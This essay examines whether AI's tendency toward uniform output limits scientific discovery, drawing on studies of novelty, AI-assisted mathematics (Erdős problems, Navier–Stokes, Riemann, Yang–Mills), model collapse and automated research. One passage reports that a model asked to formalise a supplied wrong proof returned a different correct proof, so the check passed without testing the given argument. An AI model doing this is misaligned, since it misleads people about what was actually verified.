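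Most of this evidence predates language models. The most common tools in the data include support vector machines, an older method for sorting data into categories, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of recent generative AI preliminary. The narrowing also probably has a different cause. They found that researchers used AI most in areas with plenty of data, because the tools work best there. Scientists can therefore crowd into the same problems without receiving similar suggestions.

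An example shows why this could matter. Suppose 100 scientists each try a different approach to a problem, and every approach has a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63 percent. A new tool then doubles one approach's chance to 2 percent, and 59 other scientists switch to that approach. Each of them is now twice as likely to succeed, but only 41 approaches remain, and the chance that the field solves the problem falls to 34 percent.

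Concentration can still be worthwhile if the tool is good enough. In the example, the field would be as likely to succeed as before if the tool raised the shared approach's chance of success to about 45 percent. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures from known examples, may have been good enough. The measured narrowing is also far smaller than in the example. If it meant losing five of 100 approaches, the field's chance of success would fall only from 63 to about 62 percent.

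Hao and colleagues cannot establish from their data that AI caused either the individual gains or the narrowing. The gains remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Part of the narrowing could come from how they grouped the papers, since papers that share any method are likely to resemble one another. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other tool would help settle this.

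*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and receives more citations in both the short and the long term. Papers that adapt AI creatively to their field do especially well. These findings can be true even if AI makes work more alike, since readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment rated the stories written with AI as more novel, though those stories were also more like one another. The study reports only associations, and it acknowledges that its measures of creativity are indirect.

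There is less evidence about how language models affect scientific publishing. Burtch cites a 2026 study in which Gartenberg and colleagues examined submissions to a single major academic journal around the time language models appeared. They argue that pressure to publish may lead researchers to use the models to write more papers, with worse writing and a narrower range of topics.

### More papers, less progress?

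Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, make a broader argument that does not depend on AI making work more alike. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of scientific papers grows exponentially but progress does not keep up. They grant that AI may benefit individual scientists, but deny that science as a whole must therefore benefit. In their view, science is better than markets at rewarding truth but worse at absorbing technological shocks, and AI has so far been, on balance, an unhealthy shock.

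If AI helps scientists publish more papers, each scientist could end up learning of fewer important results, because their time to read is limited. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 contain an important result. A scientist who reads 100 of them at random finds five important results on average. If AI triples the number of papers to 3,000 but the number of important ones rises only to 60, the same scientist finds two. The field has made slightly more discoveries, but each reader learns of fewer than half as many. AI could reverse this effect if it also helped readers find the important papers.

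The argument is plausible, but the growth in papers cannot confirm it, because that growth began long before scientists used language models and progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers. The randomised experiments establish cause only for short tasks such as stories and essays. It is therefore unproven that language models are narrowing science, although the incentives that could lead to it are real.

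### When uniformity is the aim

In routine work, less variety is often an improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research on AI at work, describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser. It can improve weaker employees' work by giving them drafts, structure and examples, but it may also make their work more alike. If a company wants every customer to get the same correct answer about a refund, most of the variety lost is mistakes. Shared conventions also help programmers read each other's code, and much of the convergence on Kaggle was of this kind.

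When people can say in advance what a good result looks like, as with a standard letter, copies of one good answer are enough. Variety is more useful in work like a novel or a research programme, where nobody can specify a good result beforehand and each different attempt may reveal something the others missed. Many projects contain both kinds of work, so a scientist could have a model format the data and draw the charts but choose the hypothesis themselves.

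Burtch expects approaches to converge more in everyday programming than on Kaggle, because a developer who only wants a bug fixed may not care how the model fixes it. This convergence can be harmful even if every fix is good enough by itself. Suppose 1,000 companies each write their own version of a routine program, and each version has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. About ten companies will have a flawed program. If all 1,000 use the same version from a model, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that every company has the flaw at once.

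The Kaggle data may contain an example of such a shared weakness. Contestants can see how their programs score on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a hidden part. Burtch found that scores fell further on the hidden part in contests where the programs were more alike. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if many contestants had made the same mistake.

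## Would sameness rule out superintelligence?

According to the homogenisation argument, superintelligence is out of reach because models produce similar output. This follows only if a model that usually gives typical answers cannot give an untypical one, even when someone asks it thousands of times and keeps only the best result.

### Typical answers and best answers

Studies of sameness measure what a model usually produces, but a discovery depends on the model's best output, as long as someone can recognise it. In the earlier example of preference training, the raters' taste for the familiar cut the probability of the least likely of three answers from 10 percent to 0.4 percent. If that answer were the right one, a researcher would need about 560 attempts instead of 22 for a 90 percent chance of seeing it. With less variety, finding the answer takes about 25 times as many attempts, but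 the model can still produce it.

Search with a checker takes advantage of this. A model proposes many candidates, a program tests them, and the software puts the best ones into the prompt for the next round. From the second round on, the model suggests changes to a candidate that may already be unlike anything in its training text. Even if each change is ordinary, a hundred in a row can lead to something atypical.

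The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, and the system runs each edited version and keeps the promising ones to edit further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method, from 1969, took 49. It also found a 23 percent speedup for a piece of code that Google uses to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and improved on it on about 20 percent.

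In all these cases a computer could score a candidate reliably and with little compute. The method is much weaker when the checker makes mistakes, because good candidates are rare. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real breakthrough, and the checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates it accepts the breakthrough and about ten failures, so only one accepted candidate in 11 is real. For 99 percent of accepted candidates to be real, the checker would have to wrongly accept no more than about one failure in a million. Software that checks formal proofs can be that reliable, but a model that grades business plans or short stories cannot.

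Even in mathematics, most open problems have no easy test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that some problems can be solved by finding an object, such as a particular graph, that is hard to find but easy to check. The vast majority require a proof of a general statement. Many of these proofs can be checked with proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of an argument. But someone still has to state the goal precisely in advance, and nobody can do that for a good novel or a promising new field of research.

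### Did AI solve open problems or look up the answers?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. This is what we would expect if the homogenisation argument is right.

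Bloom later helped design a stricter test. From the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. The models had no internet access, only an offline library of older papers, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

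One of Astra's two solutions contradicted what Erdős expected. He and two colleagues had considered how many colours an infinite network needs if points joined by a line must have different colours. They suspected that it could need infinitely many even if every finite part came extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the finite parts come close enough to needing two. In further attempts with larger budgets, it also refuted a conjecture about sums of whole numbers that Erdős dated to 1931. A model that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would not have produced these results.

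They are weaker evidence that the *ideas* were new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to tell whether that happened here. But Quanta Magazine describes one AI solution from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, which is good evidence that the idea was new and useful.

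The returns to more attempts diminished quickly. The main test cost about $10,000 per solution, including the failures. All of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solution. 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a newer OpenAI model, so a better model seems to have helped more than further attempts with the old one.

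The scores may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and three prize problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced an answer worth publishing for about 9 percent of the problems.

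OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version by then. The rest depend on human reviewers, who may need years to read them. The collection shows that one model can produce results across many fields of mathematics, but people chose the problems, and a correct proof may still be unimportant or already known.

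OpenAI's most famous claim, from September, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents produced a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, though OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the prize.

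Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the proof's two versions, a paper and a Lean program, do not match. In one lemma, the paper version bounds a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound differs in both its statement and its proof. The researchers also show how such a mismatch can hide a mistake. When they gave Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for a Lean version, it returned a different, correct proof, so the Lean check succeeded without testing the argument they had supplied.

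Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean program does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. As of early November, the theorem had strong support, but mathematicians still had to check the written argument, the part they could learn from.

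People also contributed more to this result than the figure of 10,000 agents suggests. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, which was useful because it suggested that a solution was within reach. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a simpler, related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the simpler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

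Alpöge's own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, has passed stricter checks. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through two independent proof checkers without finding an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library also certified both the statement and the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). The proof is good evidence that a person and a model can find something new together, but it cannot show whether Claude would have found the approach alone.

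In October, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces of nature, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem, and it gives a clearer idea of where the models' originality may end. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean program stated the right problem, though they do not claim to fully understand the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, persistence with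 known techniques would no longer convincingly explain what the models can do.

### The disputed enzyme

Outside mathematics, there is less evidence, and it is harder to interpret. On 23 September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

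The dispute is about where the idea came from, not the enzyme itself. Claude may have made a real advance if the group's findings contained only part of the essential step, but if they contained all of it, Claude may have just developed or explained it. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the full record of what the researchers told the model. Until they have it, the case is weak evidence of originality and no evidence that a model could have made the discovery alone.

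The fourth premise, that superintelligence requires ideas and methods not found in existing work, may well be true. But the 2026 results in mathematics show that a system trained to produce probable text can sometimes find such ideas and methods, at least when software can check the answers. Anyone making the homogenisation argument therefore has to explain why this could not happen in other fields, or why it would stop.

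### Does uniform output spoil later training?

One possible reason for this sameness is that models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. If each generation leaves out some of the rare material it was trained on, the next has less of that material to learn from. Researchers call this model collapse.

If one text in a collection of 100 contains an unusual idea, a model that learns the collection perfectly has a 1 percent chance of including the idea in each new text it writes. If it writes 100 texts, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the idea, and a model trained only on those texts could not recover it. Repeating the process eventually eliminates the idea in 99 cases out of 100, even though no model is biased toward common ideas. Models that produced common ideas more often than their training texts did would lose the unusual one sooner.

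Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

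Developers can avoid most of the damage by adding new text to the old instead of replacing it. In the example, the original text with the unusual idea would then stay in the collection permanently. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, a factor that never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language and image models gave a similar result.

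Later work is less reassuring about some kinds of synthetic text. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that, in a simplified setting, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. In the pre-training experiments by Kang and colleagues, web pages rewritten by a model caused no such harm, but mixtures containing invented textbooks showed signs of it. A model's average loss can also stay low while rare ideas become rarer, because those ideas make up so little of the text.

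Checking a model's output adds information that the model did not have. If a model writes a Lean proof that refutes an old conjecture, later models can learn something from it that no earlier text contained. Training on AI output could therefore widen what models know in mathematics and programming, while narrowing it in fields where nobody can easily separate good new ideas from bad ones.

### Agents that miss the same mistakes

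A laboratory run by AI agents might consist of thousands of copies of one model. As with repeated attempts, adding copies helps little if they all fail in the same way. If 2 percent of the flaws in their results are undetectable to every copy, at least 2 percent will get through review, however many copies take part.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

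An experiment or a proof checker can catch an error that every agent overlooks, but it cannot suggest an idea that none of them has. The evidence on the variety of ideas is more encouraging, because a model that names the same tree almost every time can still find several routes to a difficult proof. After a first, superficial look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six solutions to the network problem contained three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to another problem also contained three. Its two refutations of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same.

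Developers can also create variety on purpose. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. It encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and only later passed the most useful insights between them. If all 10,000 agents had shared everything from the start, they might have settled on one approach too early.

Astra had produced the Lean version of OpenAI's proof, but Bastounis and colleagues were the ones who found the mismatch. When they later asked Astra about one lemma, it found the discrepancy in less than four minutes, but they had already told it where to look. Knowing where to look may be the harder part. According to the description of one Dwarkesh Podcast episode, models can already implement and run experiments fairly well, but have trouble choosing the next question and escaping dead ends.

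Human researchers share blind spots too. They learn from the same textbooks, and for decades nobody found the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. Agents with blind spots can still speed up research as long as they miss different things from the people they work with. Fully automated research would lose that advantage, because people would no longer notice what the agents miss.

### Can AI practise AI research?

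Lambert gives the most specific account of how AI research could speed up without leading to general superintelligence. Many parts of building a model can be measured clearly, such as the tokens a chip processes per second or the cost of an answer. He expects agents to optimise these until models run close to the limits of the hardware. He also thinks it reasonable that AI will automate pre-training research, at least on model design and data selection, within two to three years. But he means research that improves the current kind of model. AI could become far cheaper and more useful this way without having economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

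Lambert expects models to make many discoveries in biology and chemistry by connecting findings from small communities of scientists who rarely talk to one another. He is unsure whether this would begin a new era or only speed up what science was already doing. In his earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he saw no sign that language models were following the path of AlphaGo, the Go program that became far stronger than any person through reinforcement learning in one narrow field.

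Patel compares AI research with mathematics partly because results in both are easy to check. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he also argues that progress in both fields comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. Wherever developers can check answers and let models practise thousands of times, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel expects the same to happen in AI research, and that automated engineers would then build tens of thousands of times as many training tasks as exist now.

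Less than a year earlier, Patel (2025) was much more doubtful. He wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were really close to learning as people do, the whole approach of training on checkable outcomes would be "doomed". Companies were teaching models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A humanlike learner would not need this. The results in mathematics since then are a good reason for him to change his mind about how far practice can go, but they do not show that practice in one field produces a general learner.

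The comparison is strongest for efficiency, which engineers can measure immediately. It is weaker for research on new kinds of models, where results from small experiments may not carry over to large ones. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* also warns that automated research would by default concentrate on whatever is measurable. If every agent tries to improve the same few scores, research could become more uniform even if the agents' methods differ.

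Lambert and Patel could therefore both be right about the next few years, since both expect AI to automate much of the work of improving models. They disagree about whether AI that is skilled at measurable problems will also become good at choosing problems and at work without clear scores. So far, agents have done the engineering for research papers well but produced research that experts rejected. It is also uncertain whether companies can get good enough practice material. Lambert reports that researchers consider much of what companies now buy for reinforcement learning very low quality. He thinks this can be fixed, and fixing it would favour Patel's view, although realistic practice in medicine or management might still require real patients and companies.

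### Experiments, factories and slow feedback

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale and wrote the Korea Times article, argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear. His example is the race to build an aeroplane. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design had worked only in small models, and the full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aeroplane that the pilot could constantly correct.

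The table shows how much feedback speed matters if a discovery takes 100 rounds of testing, each depending on the result of the last.

| Time for one test | Example | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Running a program | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 day | Training a small model | More than 3 months |
| 5 years | Following patients after a treatment | 500 years |

More agents cannot shorten any of these times, though better agents could need fewer rounds. If AI cut the number of rounds from 100 to 5, the medical discovery would still take 25 years. Mukunda therefore doubts the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He adds that Amodei himself has pointed out a similar limit in particle physics, where there is too little accelerator data to choose between the many theories.

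These limits would slow a superintelligence's work more than they would prevent one from existing. Human biologists face them too, so an AI could be far better than the best of them at designing experiments and interpreting the results, and still have to wait years for cells and patients to respond. The limits would delay superintelligence itself if AI can become that good at biology only by practising on real experiments, because a data centre full of agents could not replace that practice, however varied their ideas were.

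The Wrights' wind tunnel also suggests a way around slow feedback, since it let them test wings faster than by building and flying an aeroplane for each one. AI could similarly help build simulations of cells, materials or factories and search them at computer speed. But simulations can mislead, as Langley's small models misled him about his full-sized aeroplane. A simulation is only as reliable as the real measurements behind it, and those still take as long to collect as the experiments take to run.
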